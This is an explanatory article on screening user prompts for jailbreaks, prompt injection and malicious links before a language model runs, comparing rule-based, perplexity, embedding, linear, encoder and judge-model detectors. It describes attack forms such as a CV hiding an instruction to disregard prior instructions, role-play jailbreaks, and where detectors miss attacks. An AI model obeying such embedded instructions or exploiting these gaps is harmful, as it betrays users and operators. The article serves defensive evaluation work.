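# Screening user prompts for jailbreak attempts and malicious links before a language model runs

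## What is screened, and at what point

Input screening means checking a prompt before a large language model answers it. A large language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now use these models in customer-service chats, coding tools and office software, and anyone who can use one of these products can try to misuse it. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but the training has gaps, so many services also check prompts with a small classifier, a lookup of known bad web addresses, or both. When the check flags a prompt, the service can refuse it, log it or send it for a more thorough check, and the large model (the main model) may never run.

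There are two arguments for screening prompts before the main model runs. A blocked prompt uses no time on the expensive chips that run the model, and it cannot manipulate a model it never reaches. Both arguments depend on where the check sits, what it looks for, how often it errs and what the service does with the result.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer uses the chat window on an airline's website to ask to move a flight. Her browser sends the message to the airline's application, which is ordinary software, and the application puts a system prompt in front of it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a system prompt as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer. Here the instructions might be to speak for the airline and leave refunds to staff. The application may also add earlier turns of the conversation and documents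 it has looked up, such as the fare rules. It combines all of this into one long text for the model.

The main model processes that text as tokens, short chunks of about four characters each according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Running a trained model on a prompt to get a response is called inference. It happens on accelerators, which are GPUs and similar chips that do many multiplications in parallel, and it has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and stores intermediate results for later use. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, using each new token to compute the next. A check that blocks a prompt can save the computation only for phases that have not yet run.

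Model Armor, a screening service that Google sells for use with its own and other companies' models, inspects text both before and after the language model runs. It first inspects the prompt that the user gives the application. The prompt then goes to the model, possibly in a sanitised version without, say, the user's card number. Model Armor also inspects the model's response before the user receives it, again possibly sanitised. Google Cloud advises customers to configure the two screens separately because the risks differ. The settings for prompts focus on jailbreak attempts, injected instructions and uploads of sensitive data, while those for responses focus on leaks, harmful text and malicious links.

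According to Google Cloud's product page, *Model Armor*, an application can call the service through an API, or the service can screen traffic in line, either at a gateway or inside Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models. With the API, the developer writes code that submits text, waits for a verdict and acts on it. In-line screening needs no such code in the application. A developer who uses the API chooses which text to submit, and could easily submit the user's prompt but forget a web page that the application fetched for the user. An in-line screen checks everything that passes through its point in the system, but misses text that takes another route. Google Cloud says the service uses a mixture of fixed rules, machine-learning models and reasoning models, so not every screen is a small classifier.

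Model Armor's "enforcement type" setting determines what happens after it detects a violation. In "inspect only" mode, Model Armor logs the violation and the prompt still goes to the main model. Customers can use this mode to test a policy on live traffic or watch for new kinds of attack, but it is useful only if they have turned on logging. In "inspect and block" mode, Model Armor logs the event and also returns a verdict to block. According to Google Cloud's description of the modes, the calling service or another component that enforces the policy must then stop the request, though Google Cloud says less precisely in several places that Model Armor blocks the prompt. The message the user sees also depends on how the application's developer chose to handle a block.

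A flag in the log is weak evidence that a prompt was stopped. The customer may be running in inspect-only mode, or the application may have a bug in how it handles blocks. Google sensibly recommends starting in inspect-only mode, studying the logs and switching to blocking later. Until then, a new deployment may save no accelerator time and keep no attacks from reaching the model.

### Three targets for a detector

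A screen can look for a plainly stated harmful request, a jailbreak attempt or a prompt injection. People often confuse these, and vendors sometimes sell one detector for two of them.

A harmful request asks for something that the service's rules forbid. When the request is undisguised, as when a user asks for help writing ransomware, a classifier only has to decide whether the rules forbid the subject. Those rules are a policy choice, so they can differ between companies. Model Armor has filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit text and dangerous content. Google Cloud defines dangerous content as content that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities. In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides computer security requests more finely, into prohibited use (ransomware, destructive malware, sabotage of power or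 water systems), high-risk dual use (writing exploits, penetration testing), low-risk dual use (scanning publicly accessible systems) and benign use (debugging, patching, analysing logs).

A jailbreak attempt is a prompt written to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. Microsoft defines it by its result, as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, as Kumari reports in *Explained* for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Only the purpose is useful to a screen, because it runs before the main model has answered and has no result to judge. At that point, an attempt that the model would have refused looks much the same as one that would have worked.

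NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the standard example. A recruiter's system tells a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview. If the model acts on that line, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. This is indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text where the system will later pick it up and may never touch the system himself. In direct injection, a user types the overriding instruction into the chat window.

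Prompt injection works because the application sends the developer's instructions and untrusted text to the model through the same channel. Similarly, in an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly written site executes them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the engine can never treat the data as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix because they only predict the next token in a sequence. On his account, detectors are an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, in which case screening can only make a successful attack less likely.

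Definitions differ on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. He applies it only when trusted and untrusted text are joined, according to a repost in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, defines the term more broadly, covering any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The Japanese edition of that entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, classes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques that can each enable the other.

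Willison's usage is better for thinking about screens because it separates two conflicts. In a jailbreak, the user acts against the company that made the model's rules. An injection sets the author of some text against the application that processes it, and often against a user who has done nothing wrong. Refusing the user is a reasonable response to a jailbreak attempt but a poor one when the user is someone like the recruiter, who only wanted the CVs scored.

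Harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections can each occur alone. The man asking openly for ransomware has tried no jailbreak and injected nothing. Someone who copies a persona script from a forum, in which the model plays a character without rules, to get a rude limerick has attempted a jailbreak but requested nothing seriously harmful. The line hidden in the CV is an injection meant to get the applicant an interview, which no safety training forbids, and a filter for hate speech or dangerous goods would not flag it. The three can also occur together. NIST describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt and makes the model produce restricted output.

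Detectors reflect these differences. Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small open classifiers from Meta. The model card for the larger one, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful or the attack is likely to ...". The correct verdict on a polite request for ransomware is therefore "benign". Meta presents the classifier as a complement to guardrails for harmful content, but an operator who installs it alone may wrongly believe that the service now has a safety filter. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and rely only on a filter trained on harmful subjects, which may miss an attempt to override instructions in a prompt about a job interview.

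Meta has also narrowed what its classifier is meant to detect. Its earlier model, described in *Prompt Guard 86M*, sorted text into benign, injection and jailbreak. Prompt Guard 2 has no separate injection label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because Meta found that objective "too broad to be useful". Recipes, manuals, contracts and many work emails contain instructions, but hardly any of them are attacks.

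### Four prompts that are hard to label

Suppose a computer security student pastes in a well-known jailbreak script and asks why it used to work. The screen should let her prompt through, because she is asking about the script rather than using it, and safeguards are hardly meant to withhold explanations of an old, public trick. Anthropic's list of benign uses, for comparison, includes education and discussion of widely known security practices. But her prompt contains the same text an attacker would send, and Meta reports that its training method makes prompts similar to known attack text reliably produce the highest scores, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. Her question would therefore probably score high too. Exempting quotations from the classifier would not solve this, because an attacker can put quotation marks around a real attempt. The right decision depends on whether the main model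 would explain the script or adopt its persona, which can't be determined from the prompt alone.

A translator may submit text that someone else wrote, such as a hotel's letter asking guests to reply with their arrival time. A good translation keeps that request, and it would also keep a sentence telling the model to stop translating and recommend the hotel. The screen should normally let both texts pass, because a translation service that rejected every text containing a command would lose most of its customers. The decision depends partly on whether the instruction addresses a guest or the model, but more on what the model can do. Following an embedded instruction may spoil a paragraph if the model can only return text to the translator, but it could do real damage if the model has access to the translator's mailbox. Blocking the text or sending it for human review is much easier to justify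 in the second case.

The novelist's case depends mostly on whether the text contains usable detail. A stabbing in a thriller may be unpleasant, but it neither promotes a harmful activity nor gives anyone access to one, so it should pass under Google's definition of dangerous content. If the villain tells his apprentice how to make a poison, with quantities, a reader could follow the recipe even though it appears in fiction. Screeners have reason to be suspicious here because, as Kumari describes, role-play is a familiar form of jailbreak in which the forbidden request is presented as a part for the model to play. A workable test is to ask whether the request would be acceptable without the story. The operator's audience also matters, so a homework app for ten-year-olds can reasonably refuse the stabbing, while a writing tool for adults should allow it.

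A security analyst might paste a phishing link and ask whether it is safe to open. A URL filter would be right to flag the link, but blocking the request would be wrong because the filter is meant to help people like the analyst. Anthropic lists threat hunting, incident response and even reverse engineering malware as benign. The right verdict depends on what the system will do with the address. It can safely discuss the address as text, but not repeat it to someone else as a clickable link. Fetching the page might be worse, since the page could contain instructions that an attacker wrote for the model. A sensible service would let the question through but forbid the fetch, which requires more than a yes-or-no verdict on the prompt.

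Much of the information needed to decide these cases is missing from the text being screened. Anthropic notes that in high-risk security work, the same request can come from a hired tester or a criminal, and the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that receives only the prompt cannot check either. Anthropic expects to block such requests from everyone until it has better ways of limiting access to known good actors. It also maintains what it calls a safety margin, a range of benign and low-risk requests that the classifier blocks out of caution, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Honest users therefore have some legitimate requests refused, which may well be justified in computer security but is much harder to defend when the request is for help with a novel.

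### Before, during and after the answer

In the cases of the student, the translator and the novelist, screening the prompt means guessing what the main model would say. Later checks involve less guesswork but take more computation.

Only screening before inference can avoid both prefill and decode for a rejected prompt. But it delays every prompt, including harmless ones, because the main model can't start until the screen finishes. A service can avoid this wait by running the screen and the main model at the same time and cancelling the request if the screen flags it. Users then notice little or no delay, but the model has already done some or all of the prefill by the time a prompt is flagged.

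Kumari describes activation classifiers that OpenAI is developing, which monitor the model's internal signals as it generates a response and can interrupt the response or block a tool call (a request by the model to operate other software). By then the accelerator has done all of the prefill and part of the decoding, but the classifier can use evidence of how the model is handling the prompt, which would help with the student's quoted script.

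A check after generation can examine the complete answer. It can confirm that the translator received a translation and that the novelist's villain named no quantities. It does not save any of the main model's computation, because the model has already finished, and it can also discard useful output. In an example from Google Cloud, a model's summary of some web pages includes one known phishing link, and Model Armor blocks the entire response. If the model can take actions, checking its final answer may also come too late, since withholding that answer does not recall an email the model has already sent.

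Services can use all of these together. Anthropic lists classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Offline monitoring examines traffic afterwards, so it cannot stop an attack as it happens.

### Counting the errors

A screen that uses a classifier usually produces a score before a verdict. In Meta's example code, Prompt Guard 2 gives a two-word greeting a jailbreak score of 0.001. The service flags prompts that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Model Armor offers three confidence levels instead of a numeric threshold.

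Take an invented day's traffic of 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are attacks. At some threshold the screen sorts them like this:

| | Attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 |

If a screen receives 10,000 prompts, 200 of them attacks, and flags 180 of the attacks and 98 of the harmless prompts, its recall (the share of attacks it flags) is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, is about 65% (180 of 278). Its flag rate, the share of all prompts it flags, is 2.8%. Attackers care about recall, honest users about the false-positive rate, reviewers of flagged prompts about precision, and whoever pays for the review about the flag rate. Precision and flag rate also depend on the base rate, the share of attacks in the traffic (here 2%), so they can differ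 between services that use the same classifier.

Lowering the threshold moves prompts from the bottom row to the top in both columns, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, is a common one-number grade for a classifier, with 1 as the best possible value. A recall figure is almost meaningless without its false-positive rate, and an AUC on its own can also mislead badly. On a private test that Meta built from data separate from its training sets, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 in English and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had 0.998, which looks like a small improvement. But when Meta set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts were false alarms, a rate much closer to what a busy service might tolerate, the older model caught 21.2% of attacks and the newer one caught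 97.5%.

A service can calculate its flag rate by counting flags, but it can calculate recall, precision and the false-positive rate only after someone has labelled each prompt as an attack or harmless. The student's quoted script is an attack under one labelling rule and harmless under another, and relabelling a few hundred such prompts can change a classifier's published results even if the classifier stays the same. The definition of the target matters even more. A detector built to Meta's definition could score 97.5% on a test like this one and still let through every plainly worded request for ransomware, because those requests would not count as attacks.

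## How a classifier recognises a jailbreak attempt

A screen turns a prompt into a score or a verdict. It can do this with a text search that takes microseconds or by running a language model for several seconds. Faster methods depend on the surface of the text, such as particular words, strange characters or a resemblance to a stored attack. Slower methods use a model that has learned how words change one another's meaning, which helps when an attack and a harmless request share most of their vocabulary. It is hard to say how much more accurate the slower methods are, because published results depend heavily on which prompts the researchers tested.

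### Rules, improbable text and known attacks

The simplest screen searches the raw text for each pattern in a list and reports whether it matched. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen with several stages, now usually known as PromptScreen. Two of them work this way. One uses regular expressions, a notation for describing strings, to find system commands, invisible characters, signs of data being sent out, and links to remote images that could leak information when a browser displays them. The other uses YARA, a tool malware analysts use to match files against rules, and logs the name of each matching rule.

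An operator can explain every block that a rule causes, but rules miss paraphrased attacks. Rao and colleagues also tried a scorer that counted suspicious keywords and repeated tokens, but dropped it because it flagged harmless prompts that contained common words and missed newer attacks that reworded the same idea. For example, "ignore" was one of the keywords, so asking whether it is safe to ignore a frost warning would have raised a prompt's score.

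A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is. It needs a language model, though a small one will do, to give each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, the perplexity is

PPL = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ]

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and if the probability is 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen value. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) cites an early proposal for such a filter, *Detecting language model attacks with perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023).

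The filter is suited to detecting attacks in which a program has searched for a string of tokens that makes a model comply. Such strings often look like random word fragments, which no language model would predict. A persona script or an invented emergency is written in ordinary sentences, so it has about the same perplexity as other prose and the filter lets it through. The filter can also flag harmless but unusual text, such as a list of part numbers or a message in a language that the small model had little of in its training data.

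Because the formula takes an average, a short anomaly can go unnoticed in a long prompt. Suppose 20 tokens in a 400-token prompt each have a probability of 1 in 5,000, and the rest each have a probability of 1 in 20. The 20 unlikely tokens raise the perplexity only from 20 to about 26. Scoring short windows separately would expose the anomaly, but it would probably flag more part numbers too.

A third method compares the prompt with stored attacks. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The screen embeds the new prompt and finds the nearest stored attack by cosine similarity, which is a·b / (|a||b|) for vectors a and b and equals 1 when they point the same way. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the screen blocks the prompt and can report which stored attack it resembled.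 This method catches paraphrased attacks better than a keyword list does, but it misses attacks unlike any in the store. It can also block a student who pastes in an old jailbreak script to ask about it, because the prompt will match a stored attack almost perfectly.

Rao and colleagues included such a database in PromptScreen. They report that a pair of trained classifiers caught 50.62% of the attacks in their test, and that the classifiers and database together blocked the same share. If both figures are right, the database caught nothing that the classifiers had missed.

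### A linear classifier on word counts

PromptScreen's main stage is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples which words suggest an attack. On an ordinary processor, it needs less computation than an embedding or a perplexity score.

The stage first simplifies the prompt. It converts the text to lower case, replaces emoji with their names, strips punctuation, discards tokens that are not purely alphabetic, removes common function words and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms. It then gives each remaining word or short phrase a TF-IDF weight. In the usual version, this is the term's count in the prompt multiplied by log(number of training prompts / number of training prompts containing the term), so a term found in nearly every training prompt gets a weight near zero. The classifier multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds the results and blocks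 the prompt if the total falls on the attack side of a boundary. PromptScreen uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places that boundary to leave the widest possible gap between attack and benign prompts.

The simplification makes the method fast but loses information. Standard lists of English function words include "not", so a customer's sentence "Do not ignore the safety instructions on the label" may become "ignore safety instruction label". Anything written in digits or symbols disappears before the classifier runs.

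Rao and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.4% for the SVM on more than 2,000 held-out prompts, against 35.1% for ShieldGemma, a Google language model that generates safety verdicts. They treat "benign" as the positive class, which reverses the usual meaning of their other percentages. By that convention, the SVM caught 96.5% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless prompts, while ShieldGemma caught 4.6% of attacks and flagged about 2% of harmless prompts. Rao and colleagues misread these results in their discussion, where they praise the SVM for rarely blocking harmless prompts and say that ShieldGemma blocks nearly everything, when it let almost everything through.

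A false-positive rate of 13% would be too high for most live services. The rate might be even higher on real traffic, because Rao and colleagues removed harmless prompts that could plausibly resemble attacks. The frost warning and the safety label might therefore have been excluded from the test. About two-thirds of the test prompts were attacks, so a screen that blocked every prompt would have been about 67% accurate, nearly twice ShieldGemma's accuracy.

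The accuracy comparison is also unfair to ShieldGemma. The researchers trained the SVM on more than 28,000 prompts from the same corpus as the test, but used ShieldGemma as released. ShieldGemma also checks text against guidelines on harmful content. A prompt that tries to override instructions without naming a harmful subject may break none of these guidelines, and passing it would then be the correct result under them.

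The paper's speed claim, 47 seconds against about 450, compares two stacks of defences rather than the SVM and ShieldGemma alone. The stack that averaged 47 seconds combined the SVM, the attack database and the trained classifiers. The one that averaged about 450 combined YARA rules, the classifiers, the database and ShieldGemma. Both averages cover attack prompts only. The database and classifiers took 30 seconds without the SVM, which is a very long time for two small models and a lookup, so the figures may reflect the test set-up more than any of the methods. ShieldGemma is surely slower than an SVM, but this experiment doesn't show that it is ten times slower.

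*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) supports using a linear first check for reasons that don't depend on those timings. It also puts a sparse linear classifier in front of every request, but trains it on far fewer examples than PromptScreen used and attributes its performance mainly to how those examples are arranged. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) also uses a light classifier, but with embeddings instead of word counts. It compares seven such classifiers and finds that different families of attack produce different patterns of scores, so a single threshold may not suit them all.

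### One prompt through an encoder

A transformer encoder uses the same kind of layers as a large language model but generates no text. A classifier built on one takes a prompt, such as a novelist's request to her writing assistant to "Forget my first draft and write a ruder one," and returns a probability that the prompt is a jailbreak attempt.

The encoder's tokenizer splits this into perhaps eleven tokens, with "ruder" in two pieces, and adds a special marker at the front. Each token becomes a vector of several hundred numbers. In every layer, attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so "forget" can have a different vector next to "my first draft" than next to a mention of the model's rules. A word count treats "forget" the same in both places, unless it also counts a phrase that includes the neighbouring words.

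After the last layer, the classifier needs one vector for the whole prompt. It can take the vector of the front marker or average the vectors of all the tokens. Call the result h, and pretend that it has only three numbers, (0.8, −0.5, 1.2). The final layer has learned weights w, say (1.5, 2.0, −1.0), and an offset b of −0.4. It computes a raw score called a logit:

z = w·h + b = 1.2 − 1.0 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −1.4

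The sigmoid function converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.4) ≈ 0.20

The novelist's prompt passes with a threshold of 0.5, but the service blocks it with a threshold of 0.15. If she had told the assistant to forget its safety rules, a well-trained encoder would have produced a different h, and perhaps a logit of 3, which gives a score of 0.95. Some classifiers, including Prompt Guard 2, have one output for "benign" and one for "malicious". They normally convert the two logits with a function called softmax, which gives the same answer as applying the sigmoid to the difference between them.

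The weights come from training on labelled prompts. With y = 1 for an attack and y = 0 for a harmless prompt, the usual training loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The novelist's prompt is harmless, so its loss is −log(0.80), or about 0.22. If someone had labelled it an attack, the same score would give a loss of 1.62. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y. Here it is 0.20, so training lowers the logit slightly. With the wrong label, the slope would be −0.80, and training would push the logit up four times as hard.

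The classifier bases its decision on a single vector. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, argue that this is a bottleneck when the malicious intent is spread over several turns and no single phrase reveals it. Long prompts can also make false alarms more likely. PromptScreen's trained classifiers split a long prompt into overlapping chunks and block the whole prompt if any chunk scores as an attack. If each chunk of a harmless ten-chunk document had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the document would have a nearly 10% chance of being blocked.

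### Where the labelled examples come from

Most training sets start with public collections of prompts that researchers or users have already identified as attacks. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) combined several of these collections and used scripts and a language model to produce variations on known attacks. Human annotators added hard negatives, which are harmless borderline prompts of the kind that existing screens wrongly flag. After filtering out material such as trivial duplicates, they had 120,021 prompts, of which 75,250 were safe. Without hard negatives, a classifier can get a low loss by learning that "ignore" or "override" means an attack.

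Public prompt collections have faults that better training can't fix. Le and colleagues say the common ones repeat a few old attack templates and pair them with harmless prompts as simple as greetings, so a keyword filter can score well. Other collections come from hacking games in which players try to make a model print a set phrase, and those prompts differ from attempts to steal data or get dangerous advice.

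Labels can also be disputed. Datta and Rajasekar dispute the jailbreak label on one prompt in a well-known test set. The prompt asks the model to play a linguist discussing the translation of a historical novel for a class assignment, and ends by telling the model to override all previous requests. They call it benign because its purpose is academic. Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2 does not depend on harm, so the same prompt would presumably count as an attack. A classifier trained to one of these rules will score worse on a test labelled by the other.

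### JavelinGuard and Prompt Guard 2

JavelinGuard is a family of five encoder classifiers from Javelin, a company that sells this kind of screen. The simplest, Sharanga, puts one linear layer on top of ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Mahendra learns how much weight to give each token in the summary vector, so a telling phrase can count for more than it would in a plain average. Vaishnava and Ashwina replace the final layer with large sets of decision trees. Raudra, the most complex, learns separate token weights and separate final layers for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

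Mahendra and Raudra also use focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Raudra's γ is 3. When the novelist's prompt is correctly labelled, q is 0.80 and the loss shrinks by a factor of about 130. For a prompt that the classifier gets badly wrong, with q at 0.20, the loss falls by only about half. Training therefore concentrates on hard cases, but also on mislabelled prompts, because the classifier tends to give the wrong label a low probability.

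Datta and Rajasekar tested the models on nine sets of prompts. On JavelinBench, their own set of 3,927 prompts with many near-misses, the main version of Raudra caught 91.3% of attacks and flagged 1.9% of harmless prompts, taking 39 milliseconds per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked to classify the same prompts, caught 70% and flagged 0.4%, in about 800 milliseconds. The speed difference is believable, but the accuracy difference is less certain because Datta and Rajasekar gave GPT-4o short instructions without trying to improve them, and because one company built both the classifier and the test. The near-perfect result on attacks from Garak, a tool for probing language models, is even weaker evidence because some of Raudra's training data also came from Garak.

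Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of binary classifiers built on the mDeBERTa and DeBERTa encoders, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page, *Prompt Guard 2*. One has 86 million parameters and handles several languages, while the other has 22 million and handles only English. Each takes a prompt as a single string and returns the probability that it is malicious. Neither is meant to judge a model's responses. In Datta and Rajasekar's tests, both models took roughly 16 milliseconds and the smaller was often hardly faster, so an operator with similar hardware might gain little speed by choosing it.

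Prompt Guard 2's results vary widely from test to test. The 86-million-parameter model caught 97.5% of attacks on Meta's own test. When Datta and Rajasekar ran it, it caught 82% of attacks on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, and 53% on JavelinBench, flagging 1.6% and 1.0% of harmless prompts respectively. On BIPIA, a set of indirect injections hidden in other text, it caught one attack out of 67. Mozilla.ai reports a recall of 97% on prompts from Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a model out of a password, but an F1 score of 0.24 on another public collection of injections (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best).

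The BIPIA result is largely due to how Prompt Guard 2 defines an attack. An instruction can be slipped into an email without mentioning any earlier instructions, and Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to detect instructions of that kind. The JavelinBench result is harder to explain this way, since that benchmark's labels are supposed to cover jailbreaks and direct injections. An operator who has read only Meta's figure could expect to miss one attack in forty but actually miss nearly half.

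High scores for new detectors need the same caution. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false-positive rate for the PromptSentinel-X classifier, measured on 465 prompts from a single corpus. The paper warns against comparing these figures with results on prompts from unseen sources. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it reflects only one or two mistakes among fewer than 465 harmless prompts.

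### Guard models that generate a verdict

A guard model is a language model trained to judge text. It takes the prompt, usually with a written policy, and generates a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a reason. It therefore runs both phases of inference, prefill to process the policy and prompt, then decode to generate the output. An operator can partly change what the guard model counts as an attack by editing the policy, whereas an encoder would have to be retrained.

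Meta's Llama Guard introduced the approach in 2023, and ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Aegis followed in 2024. Datta and Rajasekar note that these models usually had at least two billion parameters and tended to count harmful content as a jailbreak. This confusion helps explain ShieldGemma's poor result in the PromptScreen test. For the same reason, an early guard model's good result on harmful questions is weak evidence that it can recognise an attempt to override instructions.

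More recent guard models include Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, both from 2025. Qwen3Guard comes in versions as small as 0.6 billion parameters and has a third label, "controversial", for text that may be safe or unsafe depending on the operator's rules. gpt-oss-safeguard uses categories supplied by the developer and explains how it applied them. Le and colleagues compared both with a general language model that had not been specially trained as a guard.

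### The Singapore judge

Le, Goh and Tang work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which runs a central screening service for public-service chatbots. The service uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model from Google, as a judge. Only its instructions and required answer format specialise it for the task.

The judge receives the whole conversation, so it can connect a harmless opening with a later request that depends on it. It is instructed to disregard any academic, fictional or technical framing and identify the underlying request. It then sorts that request into a category, such as an ordinary workflow command, a factual overview, a detailed method for doing harm or an attempt to bypass safeguards, and rates the possible harm. Before giving its final verdict, it must write a short criticism of its draft verdict. If the draft flags the prompt, the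 judge must consider whether the prompt could be a legitimate command in assertive language. If the draft passes the prompt, it must consider whether the user is asking for harmful methods without any sign of a defensive purpose.

Finally, the judge returns a yes-or-no verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which the service converts into one of six scores from 0 to 1. These scores are much coarser than an encoder's output, so an operator who wants a false-positive rate of exactly 1% may find that no threshold gives it.

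For the test, Le and colleagues chose 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic, including commands that resemble attacks. They added 159 attacks that GPT-4o wrote against the chatbots and refined over several rounds in an automated process. The false-positive rates in this table are calculated from the precision and recall that Le and colleagues report.

| Screen | Type | Seconds per prompt | Recall | False-positive rate |
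|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Encoder | 0.04 | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| ProtectAI | Encoder | 0.04 | 39.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Guard model | 1.00 | 54.1% | 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard model | 0.53 | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Judge | 1.52 | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Judge | 4.04 | 78.6% | 0.4% |

The deployed judge caught more than five times as many attacks as Prompt Guard with slightly fewer false alarms, but it took almost 40 times as long. The timings are only roughly comparable, because the encoders and Qwen3Guard ran on a laptop chip while the other models ran on remote servers. Even so, a service that waits for this judge before starting the main model adds a second and a half to every harmless request.

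Part of the gap in recall comes from differing definitions of an attack. Under its instructions, the judge should flag "explain how phishing works" because the user has stated no defensive purpose. Prompt Guard 2 is supposed to pass it, and Anthropic's list of benign uses, which includes education, would probably allow it too. Many of the test attacks relied on invented crises or fictional settings, which need not contain any explicit attempt to override instructions. The same team wrote the judge's instructions and chose the attack types, and the instruction to disregard fictional framing closely matches one of those types. It is therefore unsurprising that the judge did better than models built for other definitions.

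Gpt-oss-safeguard is the more informative comparison because, like the deployed judge, it can apply a written policy. Its recall was 13 percentage points lower, but it flagged half as many harmless prompts and took about a third of the time. The better choice depends on how the service weighs missing an attack against refusing a citizen's harmless prompt.

Le and colleagues' result for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails should probably be disregarded. They report a precision of 7.1% and a recall of 37.1%, which would mean that the product flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts in this test set and missed most of the attacks. Random guessing would do better, which suggests a reversed label or a faulty configuration.

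Le and colleagues also found that their structured answer format gave a higher F1 than the more direct prompt in OpenAI's Guardrails library with every model they tried. Letting the models reason privately before answering lowered F1 in every case, perhaps because the answer format already contains the useful reasoning. Combining judges helped only a little. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini together reached an F1 of 0.896, against 0.880 for GPT-5.1 alone, and every group of four did worse than the best group of three drawn from it.

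The team acknowledges that 929 prompts is a small test, so small differences between the judges should be ignored. The judge with the highest recall, 91.8%, caught only eight more jailbreak attempts than the deployed model. A judge can also return different verdicts on the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so a user whose question is refused may succeed by sending it again.

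### A verdict without decoding

The Singapore judge writes out a category, a criticism and a verdict, which takes time. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a security model from the company Alias Robotics, with about four billion parameters, that can answer the same kind of question without generating a token. The name CTO, sometimes written CT0, refers to the model's architecture.

The input is a single sequence containing the prompt under test, a question such as whether the request is an attack, and the possible answers. A special marker closes each answer, and a last marker shows where to make the decision. The model performs one prefill over the whole sequence. A small added component, or head, with 1.3 million parameters then compares the vector at the decision marker, h_d, with the vector at the end of each answer, h_i:

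zᵢ = q(h_d)·k(h_i) / (√d × T), pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here q and k are learned functions that reduce each vector to d = 256 numbers. T is a constant, set to 2 after training so that the probabilities match observed frequencies more closely. The last step resembles the encoder's, but the question is part of the input, so the same head can also detect suspicious files or phishing emails.

Mayoral-Vilches tested the head on 2,210 requests from WildJailbreak, a public set in which both the 2,000 harmful requests and the 210 harmless ones are written in the style of jailbreaks. The head took about 8 milliseconds per request and reached an AUC of 0.966, which means that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 96.6% of the time. He had not trained the head on WildJailbreak, so this result is more impressive than a similar score on familiar data.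 At one threshold, the head caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones.

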